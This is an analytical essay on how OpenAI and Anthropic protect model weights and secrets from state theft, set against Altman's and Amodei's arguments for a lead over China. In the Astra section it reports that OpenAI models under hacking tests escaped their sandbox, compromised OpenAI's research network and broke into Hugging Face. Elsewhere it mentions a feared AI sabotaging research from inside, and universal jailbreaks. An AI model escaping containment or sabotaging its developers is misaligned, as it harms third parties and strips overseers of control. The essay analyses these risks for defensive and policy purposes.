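### Requests and precautions in 2025

In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, OpenAI told the White House that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It was commenting on the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's programme for keeping the United States ahead. OpenAI's five proposals were light federal rules in place of a patchwork of state laws, an export policy that would spread American AI abroad, freedom to train models on copyrighted work, more infrastructure, and faster adoption of AI by the government.

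Protection against theft, which had come first in 2024, was not one of the five proposals. In its proposal on regulation, OpenAI did make a related suggestion, that federal agencies share classified threat intelligence with AI companies. This would help, since a company that knows how a foreign intelligence service operates can look for the signs, but it is far less than the joint programme of new defences that Altman had called for eight months earlier.

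Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. He said that American models were the best in the world, but not by a long time. Much of the hearing concerned chips, electricity and data centres. Altman also said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

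This was more plainly an argument for speed than the 2024 article. Altman had also changed his position, since in May 2023 he had suggested to another Senate panel that a federal agency license the most capable models. A licence could have set the same security conditions for every developer, which would have eased the worry that a company that spends more on security falls behind its American rivals. In opposing approval before release, Altman rejected one way of setting such conditions, though he could still support separate security rules.

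OpenAI's plans abroad also made security harder. In the same week it announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme to build data centres with other governments. Each new site that runs a model needs a copy of the weights, which gives thieves another place to steal them from. In a statement on the programme's security, OpenAI acknowledged that some advanced models might be too risky to deploy at certain sites, and promised to review deployments in advance. A strict review could keep the best models at home, but would leave the foreign partners with weaker ones.

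In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tightened its security considerably. Under a system called "information tenting", only people admitted to a project could know about it. During the development of the o1 model, for example, only project members could discuss it in shared offices. OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers and required explicit approval for connections to the internet. It used fingerprint scanners to control entry to parts of its offices. It had also strengthened physical security at data centres and hired more security staff.

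Not all of these measures were new. OpenAI had described the same restriction on internet connections, at least for its research systems, in June 2024, and o1 came out that September. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had accelerated an existing effort after DeepSeek's release. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which fingerprint scanners do not prevent. The measures were suited to stopping insiders and visitors from stealing methods. They also addressed the weakness that the hacker had exploited in 2023, when employees were discussing their newest work in a shared forum.

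OpenAI's security had probably improved since 2024, while its public requests had shifted to other subjects. But the *Financial Times* described types of precaution and gave no test results, so its report does not show which attackers OpenAI could now keep out.

### What the Preparedness Framework requires

OpenAI sets out its security rules in its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025. The framework covers three dangerous abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI judges whether a model has reached one of two levels.

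| Level | What it means | What the 2025 version required |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm | Safeguards before release, and security controls that meet a "High" standard |
| Critical | The model could create a new kind of threat without precedent | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified a "Critical" standard |

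OpenAI described the High standard as a set of practices, such as studying likely threats, limiting access, checking suppliers and bringing in outside auditors. RAND's scale is instead based on what it would take to stop a given attacker. A company can follow a list of practices without knowing whether a Chinese intelligence service could steal its weights. OpenAI also judges its own compliance, with its leadership deciding after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation.

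The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI discloses the change publicly and concludes that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

A more basic problem is that the framework ties security to the harm a model could do, while Altman's article ties it to the democratic lead. A model can be very valuable in a contest with China and still be no help to a terrorist. By Altman's argument, OpenAI should protect its best model strongly even if it scores below High in all three areas. The framework's rules on self-improving AI come closest to covering this case, because a stolen model that speeds up research would help China build the next one.

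The gap has mattered less in practice since July 2025, when OpenAI first treated a product, its ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. In February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. By then its strongest models were reaching the High level anyway. No model was at the Critical level until the summer of 2026.

### Astra and the Critical level

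OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

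By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the definition, and two days later it released the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the release, reports that Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a web browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections, and 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Within 12 hours Astra also found a way to turn limited access to a hardened operating system into much wider control. The card reports more mixed results from Irregular, the security firm formerly called Pattern Labs. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

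In 2024 Altman warned that authoritarian states might build next-generation cyberweapons. Two years later, his own company held something close to one in the weights of its model Astra. OpenAI guards against misuse of Astra by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and limiting who gets the advanced functions. By OpenAI's figures, Astra with its normal safeguards completed 2.4 percent of a set of tasks that asked it to demonstrate a working attack on a software flaw. It completed 92 percent for approved defenders, who get wider access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The second figure is a better guide to what a thief could do with the weights, because a thief would escape most of these controls.

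The controls that OpenAI announced on 7 August included "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". In the system card, it mentioned encrypting Astra's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and restricting access to them more tightly. OpenAI did not say in either place whether it meant ordinary encryption of stored files or the chip-level protection it had hoped for in 2024. The two defences are very different because ordinary encryption stops protecting the weights once a machine loads the model.

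The 2025 framework had called for a halt to development until OpenAI specified a Critical standard. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new controls and let the rest continue. This complied with the framework if the new controls amounted to a Critical standard. But the announcement listed only the kinds of controls, so outsiders could not use it to check whether OpenAI had done enough.

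OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after that announcement. In four weeks a company can encrypt files and reduce the number of people with access, but it cannot construct a secure building, design a chip or investigate every employee's background. The SL5 Task Force allows years for such preparations. Astra's protection against a state must therefore have consisted mostly of what OpenAI had built before August.

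Much of the security work that OpenAI described in 2026 was meant to contain its own models. During tests of their hacking skills, some models had escaped their isolated environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research network and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company isolated programs that run code written by models, closed off routes to the internet, reduced employees' and systems' permanent access rights, and monitored models' activity far more widely. In September OpenAI said Astra's safeguards had to cover two dangers, malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself. It did not list theft of the weights, although a theft would put the model in the hands of malicious users.

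Some of this work also hinders thieves, because a spy inside the network has to move terabytes of data past many of the same barriers that hold a model in. The escape raised doubts about those barriers, since OpenAI had said in 2024 that its research network blocked all outgoing traffic to unapproved destinations. The models started inside the network. A foreign hacker would have to break in first, but an employee working for a foreign intelligence service would already be inside.

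OpenAI reported that the new controls brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it kept many projects waiting until they met the new requirements. So the company will slow down for security, at least when it fears its own models. It also announced that it would extend the Preparedness Framework because it needed a broader approach.

### Spies, staff and outside testers

Hardware and encryption offer little protection against employees whom a foreign government recruits or threatens, and OpenAI hired people with government experience to address this risk. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarised a *Financial Times* report of November 2026 that OpenAI had also recruited from the CIA. Turnstiles and "tented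 spaces" closed off parts of its offices, and meeting rooms for visitors were in a separate area from private ones. OpenAI told the newspaper that it treated protecting its technology, data and staff as "a matter of national importance".

That month OpenAI also announced that it was preparing a "security sprint" with Cathedral, an outside firm whose researchers would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. The exercise is better evidence than a list of new hires, provided that someone outside the two companies learns the result. In December the *Financial Times* reported assessments that put OpenAI no higher than SL3.

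In 2023 OpenAI's executives assumed that an intruder was a private individual and took the matter no further. By late 2026 they employed former intelligence officers on the assumption that foreign governments were trying to break in. That was the right threat to prepare for, and the change is consistent with what Altman had been saying about China. But hiring people who understand state attackers falls far short of being able to stop them.

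### The reply that Altman asked for help

Altman's defenders can answer that he raised the risk of weight theft himself. In July 2024 he told a national audience that hackers might steal model weights, made preventing this the first of his demands, and asked the government to work on it with the industry. OpenAI's 2026 policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* went further, calling on governments to require leading developers to secure the systems they control. OpenAI had also become more open with officials. When it slowed work on Astra, it voluntarily told the administration, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

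This is a good answer to the charge that Altman contradicted himself. He never claimed that OpenAI's security matched the stakes he described, and someone who believes a lead is valuable and poorly protected should ask for help protecting it.

It is a weaker answer to the charge of neglect. Altman's first demand began with what "American AI firms and industry" needed to do, so he accepted that the companies had work to do themselves. OpenAI did not need the government's permission to keep research secrets out of a shared forum, or to encrypt its most valuable checkpoints before one of them became a hacking tool. It has disclosed too little about its budgets and deadlines for the public to judge whether it could have taken such steps much sooner.

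Altman's request was also vague on security. He asked specifically for data centres and power plants, but he named no agency, law or sum of money for security. Only a state can supply some kinds of help, such as intelligence on foreign operations, background checks that draw on secret files, and test attacks on a company's defences by the government's best hackers. In 2025 OpenAI did ask for such intelligence, but by then security was no longer among its main proposals.

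Altman may have been much more specific in private. OpenAI had a former head of the National Security Agency on its board, so it could easily reach the right officials. A record of what it told them, and when, would be better evidence on the charge of neglect than anything Altman wrote in the *Post*.

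## Dario Amodei's essays on China and Anthropic's security when he wrote them

In July 2024, Sam Altman put protection against theft first among his demands. Dario Amodei made a more detailed case for a lead over China in three pieces written between October 2024 and January 2025. In making that case, he did not mention model theft. He was much franker about it when interviewers asked, and in March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for specific help preventing such theft.

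### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) is mostly a hopeful account of what AI could do for medicine, poor countries and government once a data centre can hold what he called "a country of geniuses". China is relevant to the section on democracy, where he wrote that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to avoid being overpowered by authoritarian states and to prevent human rights abuses inside those states.

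Amodei called his strategy an "entente". Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who opposes it, quotes the main passage in *The Hopium Wars*. Under the strategy, a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" (training ever larger models without delay), and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior and share AI's other benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually prefer this bargain to competing. He did not say how many months of lead the plan needed, but he thought democracies might turn their superiority into a "durable advantage".

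Theft would weaken the bargain as well as the military advantage. A country has a reason to accept the coalition's terms only if it can't get the benefits some other way, and a government with a stolen copy of a leading model could get many of them without promising anything. Amodei does not mention this danger in the passage. In February 2025 he told Jordan Schneider, the host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that security at AI companies was part of what he had meant by the supply chain. That is plausible, because he had listed blocking chips separately and so must have meant something more by the phrase. But few readers in 2024 would have guessed that it included the security of Anthropic's own model weights.

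Tegmark took "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI. He argued that an American race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both countries would lose if either succeeded, because nobody yet knows how to control AGI. On that view, better security would not solve the problem, since an AGI protected from theft could still escape its owner's control.

The writer Richard D North raised a different objection in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei’s 2024 essay, “Machines of Loving Grace”* (2025). He doubted that better AI in the West would stop authoritarian governments from doing great harm with cruder AI, at home or abroad. If he is right, a Western lead does little for people living under those governments, and they would lose little if model weights were stolen. Theft would do more damage to the lead's military purpose, which depends on the other side having weaker systems.

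### The Wall Street Journal article

Amodei's next piece, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. He wrote it with Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) wrote that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science by 2027. They wanted the United States and its allies to build such systems first, partly to advance medicine and economic growth and partly because the systems could extend American military pre-eminence. They warned that if America failed, China could overtake it economically and militarily. They thought whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades, because gains in AI would compound.

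Most of the article is about chips. China was using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import the best American chips, and Amodei and Pottinger wanted to stop this. They proposed tracking exports of AI hardware and keeping the largest and most critical data centres in the United States and its closest partners. They doubted that other countries would buy from China instead. Huawei's best chips were much weaker than Nvidia's, and there was "not a single noteworthy cluster" of them outside China.

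The article does call for "verifiable security standards", but as protection against dishonest customers who might help China get round the controls. Data centres in countries that China might use for this would have to meet the standards, and promise not to help China's AI efforts, before they could have American chips. A data centre could satisfy an inspector that no Chinese company was using its chips and still be easy for Chinese hackers to enter. Keeping the biggest sites in the United States would help somewhat with theft, because it puts the weights out of reach of foreign governments and their local staff, but hackers could still attack those sites over the internet.

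The omission is odd because Amodei and Pottinger wrote the article to advise an incoming administration that would control the intelligence agencies, and companies cannot defend themselves against a state without those agencies' help. Anthropic asked the same administration for that help two months later.

### One AI power or two

DeepSeek released its R1 model later in January. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent, and many commentators concluded that a Chinese company had matched American AI at a tiny fraction of the cost and that the chip controls must therefore have failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered even more.

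Amodei began by observing that more computing power reliably produces a better model. New methods also cut the cost of reaching any given level of ability, by his guess about fourfold each year. Companies spend the savings on a smarter model instead of buying fewer chips, because a smarter model is worth so much more. DeepSeek's V3, the earlier model on which it built R1, fitted this trend. Amodei judged that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older and cost a good deal less, though the difference in cost was far smaller than people were claiming.

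From this he concluded that building an AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would still require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He expected such an AI in 2026 or 2027. He was sure that several American companies would have the chips by then, so the question was whether China would. He thought smugglers might move the tens of thousands of chips that DeepSeek reportedly had, worth about $1 billion, but that purchases a hundred times larger would be hard to hide.

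If China got millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such models, which Amodei called a bipolar world. He did not expect the balance to last, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses of AI and, with its large industrial base, might take a commanding lead in everything. If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have the models, at least for a time. In this unipolar world, AI systems could help build better ones, so a temporary lead might become lasting. Amodei added in a footnote that he wanted to prevent military dominance by authoritarian countries and did not want to deny them AI's benefits in science and medicine.

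Amodei gave reasons to think that only the American side would have enough chips to train the strongest AI. He then described a world in which only the American side *has* the strongest AI, which does not follow if China can steal it. After a theft, China would have the model but fewer chips to run it on, an outcome somewhere between his two worlds. How much that shortage would limit China is disputed, and Amodei did not discuss it. He called export controls the most important factor in deciding which world comes about. That can be true only if theft is unlikely or a stolen model is not much use without a great many chips.

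His own figures also suggest how valuable a stolen method could be. Amodei used the term "compute multiplier" for an improvement that gives the same result with less computing power, and he listed roughly how large these are and how often leading companies find them. If ordinary progress makes training four times cheaper each year, a method that makes it *m* times cheaper is worth log *m* ÷ log 4 years of progress:

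| Saving in computing power | How often a leading company finds one | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Frequently | 1.6 months |
| 2 times | Sometimes | 6 months |
| 10 times | Once in a while | 20 months |

These are rough conversions of guesses, and a rival may discover a method independently before managing to steal it. Even so, one medium-sized secret would account for most of the seven to ten months that Amodei thought DeepSeek was behind. He also guessed that the largest American companies had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, though he expected that gap to grow greatly. A tenfold improvement would give its owner a larger advantage than that difference in chips for as long as the improvement stayed secret.

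Amodei praised DeepSeek's engineers for genuine innovations and accepted their description of how they trained V3. He took no position on reports that they had distilled Western models, and he did not hint that the company had stolen anything.

### Speed or denial

There is some support for reading Amodei's argument as a call to race that neglects security. "Scaling quickly" was one of the three means in the October essay. Amodei and Pottinger welcomed Trump's promises to build data centres faster and cut regulation. In March 2025, Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, which Amodei compared to the total added to the American grid in 2024.

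But the two texts of January 2025 are mainly about denying chips to China, and Amodei explained why to Schneider. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. He thought America would need to speed up somewhat, but the more it relied on that, the less time it would have to be careful. Export controls partly avoid this trade-off because they widen the gap without rushing American developers. With a two-year lead, he said, those developers might spend six months making sure their systems were safe and still be ahead. With no lead, they would have to fear both China's unsafe AI and China's power.

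Amodei wanted a lead over China partly so that there would be time to slow down. In principle, that view gives no reason to reject security measures for taking time, since security is one of the things that time is for. He did accept the usual argument against slowing down alone, calling it "absolutely correct" when opponents of AI legislation said that China would jump ahead if America held itself back.

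A strategy of denial needs good security more than a strategy of speed does. A company that relies on speed can hope to have a better model by the time a thief puts the old one to use. Keeping chips from China is supposed to keep the strongest AI from China, and a theft defeats that purpose. The target of a two-year lead offers some protection. If a theft erased 60 percent of it, 9.6 months would remain, enough for the six months of safety work. If a theft erased 90 percent, 2.4 months would remain, and the plan would fail. Amodei thought two years was the largest lead America could achieve, so he could not make up for a worse theft by aiming for a longer lead.

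### What Amodei said about spies

Schneider reminded Amodei that he had said in 2023 that a state would succeed in stealing weights if it made that a top priority. Amodei did not retract this. He said that keeping state attackers from the most powerful models for two years would be "quite challenging", but possible if the US government helped with counterintelligence and the models themselves helped defend the company as they got better at cybersecurity.

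Schneider pointed out that the government had failed to protect its own commerce secretary's emails, or the country's phone calls, from Chinese spies. He then moved to another question, so Amodei never answered the objection. The objection is serious because intelligence agencies can warn a company about a foreign operation without being able to secure the company's computers, and the company would still have to do much of the work. It is also uncertain how much the models would help, because attackers will have capable models too.

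Amodei described Anthropic's security as "strong but relatively ordinary for tech company security measures". The next level would stop strong non-state attackers, and only the levels beyond that would prevent theft by states. He called those "very high bars to clear". He also said that competition between the United States and China, and the need for better security at AI companies, were a large part of Anthropic's thinking when it designed these levels.

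Amodei's proposal for sharing AI with China also relied heavily on security. Asked how export controls fitted with his hopes for humanity, he said American companies could rent their models to people in China for developing drugs or producing energy more efficiently, and block requests about hydrogen bombs or finding nuclear submarines. This would reconcile his wish to share AI's benefits with his wish to deny China military dominance, but only while the weights stay on servers that the American company controls. Amodei acknowledged this when he said he did not want China to get powerful models by theft or by open release.

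In March 2025, Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that whoever became dominant in AI would have "military and economic dominance everywhere" (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). When the council's president, Michael Froman, asked what Anthropic wanted from the new administration, Amodei named export controls first, testing models for dangerous abilities second, and protection against industrial espionage third. He called export controls the most important national security policy in any field.

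Amodei said that China was known for large-scale industrial espionage and that many of the AI industry's secrets were worth $100 million but took up only a few lines of code. He was sure people were trying to steal them, "and they may be succeeding". He gave no example, so the remark shows that he considered successful theft a real possibility at the time, but not that anyone had stolen from Anthropic. He had discussed a different worry with Schneider, the theft of model weights.

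### Anthropic's requests to the White House

Amodei was summarising a submission that Anthropic had sent on 6 March for the administration's AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) made an argument missing from his DeepSeek essay, that thieves had two reasons to want American models. The models were worth billions of dollars, and they were made with chips that export controls kept from certain countries. The controls, which were the policy Amodei valued most, therefore made theft more tempting, and the submission warned that the theft of even one leading model "could significantly harm the entire export control regime".

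In the submission, Anthropic made eight requests on the security of AI companies, four of which concerned intelligence. It asked for classified and unclassified channels for sharing warnings between AI companies and the intelligence agencies, and for regular cooperation, including with the agencies of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to monitor adversaries' capabilities. It also asked the government to make foreign AI development a top target for intelligence collection and to speed up security clearances for people in the industry.

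In two more requests, Anthropic asked for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, to draw up new rules for physical and computer security at AI data centres and for confidential computing. It also wanted the government to reward better security in its terms for buying AI. Finally, it asked for a study of what protection might be appropriate for models that act very independently.

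Anthropic's requests in March 2025 were far more specific than anything Altman had asked for in public. In its submission that month, OpenAI proposed only the sharing of threat intelligence to address theft. Anthropic named agencies, described tasks, and asked for several things that no company can supply for itself. Amodei had thus told the government plainly that his company needed help, which is arguably what an executive who fears a state should do.

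Anthropic did not ask the government to make strong security compulsory. NIST would write standards, but federal contracts would be the only incentive to follow them. The company was open to legal duties in other areas, and wrote that developers should have to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security. Amodei had also told Schneider that a law can bind OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI at once, so that each knows the others are taking the same precautions. The same reasoning applies to security that slows research, which no company wants to adopt alone. Perhaps Anthropic thought it was too early to set rules when NIST had not yet written any standards, or thought the Trump administration would refuse.

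### The standard in force

Anthropic's security aims at this time came from version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic's list of versions, it was in force from 15 October 2024, the month "Machines of Loving Grace" was published, until 31 March 2025. That period includes both January texts, both interviews and the submission.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) sorts precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level has one standard for releasing a model and another for protecting it from theft. The policy placed all of Anthropic's models at ASL-2. The ASL-2 Security Standard required a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", with security reviews of suppliers, physical protection and software designed to be secure from the start.

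An opportunistic attacker looks for an easy target and moves on if the first attempts fail. Stopping such attackers corresponds roughly to SL2 on RAND's scale, two levels below what is needed to stop a leading state's routine operations. The ASL-2 standard did not commit Anthropic to stopping a determined criminal gang, let alone China. The next standard, ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, still did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

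The standard was a minimum, so Anthropic's actual defences may have been better. The company was already preparing for ASL-3, which it expected would require 5 to 10 percent of its staff to work on security and related tasks. But Amodei told Schneider and the CFR audience that Anthropic was at level two, and he did not claim that its security was stronger than that.

The required security level depended on what a model could do. ASL-3 security became necessary if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It was also the minimum if a model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress, though Anthropic expected such a model to need a higher standard that would stop states. This second trigger fits Amodei's argument about China, because he thought AI that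 improves AI could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. A model below those thresholds required only ASL-2, even if it was the best in the world.

That was close to the actual situation. In its submission, Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, as by many measures the most powerful AI system on sale anywhere. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) later confirmed that the model had not required the stronger protections. While Amodei was arguing that leadership in AI would decide military and economic power, his company's policy required it to protect what it considered perhaps the world's leading model from opportunists.

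### How well the words matched the practice

Amodei did not contradict himself. He never wrote that Anthropic could keep its models from China, and when asked, he said that its security was ordinary and that stopping a state would be very hard. Anthropic also published the standard it was working to. However, someone who read only the essays would have thought that chips were nearly the whole problem. The *Journal* article and the DeepSeek essay were about export controls and did not have to cover everything, but theft directly affects whether those controls achieve their purpose, as Anthropic told the White House five weeks after the DeepSeek essay.

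The low standard was defensible for the weights of early 2025. Amodei expected the decisive systems to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he told Schneider that the models of the time were not yet dangerous. A company that spent heavily to keep Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Chinese intelligence might have been protecting a model that would be out of date within a year.

The timetable is harder to defend. In March 2025 Anthropic thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as late 2026, about 20 months later. Its policy included no date by which it would be able to stop attacks by a state. Anthropic had not yet decided which abilities would require ASL-4, and planned to raise its security as its models crossed each threshold. That approach works for precautions a company can adopt in a few months, but not for secure buildings and specially designed chips, which take years. If Amodei believed his own forecast,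 Anthropic already needed to be preparing for state attackers. Some of its requests to the government were part of such preparation, but it had published no plan of its own with dates.

The age of the models also does not excuse weak protection for algorithmic secrets, because a rival can use a stolen method whether or not the model it went into is dangerous. Anthropic's policy defined its security standards chiefly in terms of model weights and set its thresholds by what a stolen model could help someone do. Neither criterion suited the secrets that Amodei valued at $100 million each and thought thieves might already be taking.

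## Anthropic's 2025 security standard and the attackers it leaves out

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its ASL-3 Security Standard for the first time. The standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but it does not cover Chinese spies who specifically target Anthropic.

### What triggered the standard

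Anthropic applied the stronger protection to Opus 4 without having concluded that the model needed it. Under its policy, the company had to treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold unless it could show that the model was well below that threshold. The threshold in this case was for helping beginners with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The company said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need the stronger protection.

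Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, had in mind a novice terrorist who could use Claude to make a far more destructive weapon than he could make otherwise. Kaplan said that most attacks a terrorist could carry out might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions. Anthropic did not include competition with China among its reasons.

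### Which attackers the standard covers

For each kind of attacker, the table shows whether the standard covered them on the day Anthropic activated it and which RAND level should stop them. The matches are approximate because Anthropic and RAND sort attackers differently.

| Attackers | RAND level that should stop them | ASL-3 Security Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists and opportunistic hackers | SL1 or SL2 | In scope |
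| Criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies | SL3 | In scope |
| Employees who cannot get access to systems that process weights | SL3 | In scope |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | SL3 | Out of scope |
| State hackers using broad methods on many targets | No separate class | In scope |
| Routine state operations aimed at Anthropic | SL4 | Out of scope |
| Top-priority state operations aimed at Anthropic | SL5 | Out of scope |

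The standard does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, whether with a newly devised attack or by recruiting an employee. Anthropic also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can exploit software flaws unknown to the software's makers.

Anthropic wrote that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded attackers' ability to do harm. It did not justify the exclusions by arguing that these attackers are too hard to stop.

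Anthropic's standard is therefore meant to provide roughly SL3 security against outsiders. It is meant to provide less against insiders, since RAND's SL3 should stop an employee who acts alone, including one who works with the weights. This comparison covers only intended security, and a company's actual security can be weaker or stronger.

### The main controls

Before choosing its controls, Anthropic listed six parts of a possible attack. Four are ways in: through employees' laptops and phones, through suppliers and the software Anthropic depends on, through its offices and staff, and through its cloud systems. The other two are widening limited access and getting the data out. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls against these, many of which were already good practice at other security-conscious companies.

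The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights took up two terabytes, a thief could send them out in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than 18 days, during which the security team could notice and stop it. Anthropic did not publish the size of its weights or its limits. It called the limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, so they were presumably not that low yet in May 2025.

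This control is also a step towards stopping state attackers. RAND lists physical limits on outgoing data among its SL4 measures, and Anthropic said its own limits would help it prepare to move weights onto isolated networks if necessary.

A second control requires two people to approve access to the weights. An employee who needs access has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get someone else's authorisation at the time, and the permission expires automatically. A hacker therefore can't get the weights just by taking over one employee's account, and a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. OpenAI had described a similar rule for its research systems a year earlier.

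Anthropic also allowed only approved programs to run on company devices, which blocks simpler malware. It required extra review of some changes to sensitive code and used decoys to expose intruders. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic had listed fake model weights as one such decoy.

By May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the range the company had expected. Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the initial design. Anthropic also said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some rules did not yet apply everywhere. Such exceptions are normal in a growing company, but an intruder will look for them first.

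### The change of wording on 14 May

Eight days before activating the standard, Anthropic rewrote a footnote in its policy, changing which insiders it had to stop. Both versions of the policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, but the footnote limited that commitment.

| | Version 2.1, from 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, from 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic will reduce | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
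| Insiders out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Definition of a basic insider | None | Someone with neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process weights |
| Definition of a sophisticated insider | None | Someone who has permanent access to such systems or can request temporary access |

Under the new footnote, an engineer who is allowed to request temporary access is a "sophisticated" insider regardless of skill, even if he has never made a request. Anthropic previously had to guard against such an engineer unless he was working for a foreign state. The new wording removed that requirement, although controls such as two-person approval still applied to him.

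Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". Whether that is fair depends on how many employees can request access, which the company did not say. If most researchers can, the new footnote removed much of the technical staff from the attackers the standard covers.

The change made less difference to protection from China. In version 2.1, Anthropic had already excluded state programmes that targeted it through "insider compromise". The old footnote left unclear whether that exclusion covered an unsophisticated employee whom a foreign government had bribed or threatened, but the new one put every state-compromised insider out of scope.

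Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought the few employees who might be able to steal the model did not significantly change the risk. For models that could automate a junior AI researcher's work, Anthropic mainly worried that the AI itself would sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not require theft.

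The first explanation is reasonable, though an employee who published stolen weights online would give everyone an unguarded model at once. The second is much harder to reconcile with Amodei's view that self-improving AI could make a temporary lead last. A model that can do a junior researcher's job is an early version of self-improving AI, and a rival would have good reason to steal it.

The timing suggests that Anthropic may have lowered the standard because it could not meet the old wording. The company may equally have noticed, while preparing its final assessment, that the footnote required more than the danger warranted. Anthropic published the change and its reasons before the release, but did not say whether it would have met the standard under the old wording. Without knowing that, an outsider cannot choose between the two explanations.

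### Habryka's challenge

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their cloud customers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its policy. He published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) in November, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its models. His argument has four steps:

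1. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, and nothing in it exempts teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Each of those companies runs Claude in many ordinary data centres, so each has copies of the weights on its own machines.
3. If a senior executive ordered a theft, the company's team could get almost unlimited physical access to those machines, for example by altering the access logs.
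4. A competent team with physical access could extract the weights from a running machine. Anthropic had itself helped describe protections that would make this much harder, but most were not yet standard in data centres.

Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He also did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless, but he wanted to know whether the policy constrained the company at all.

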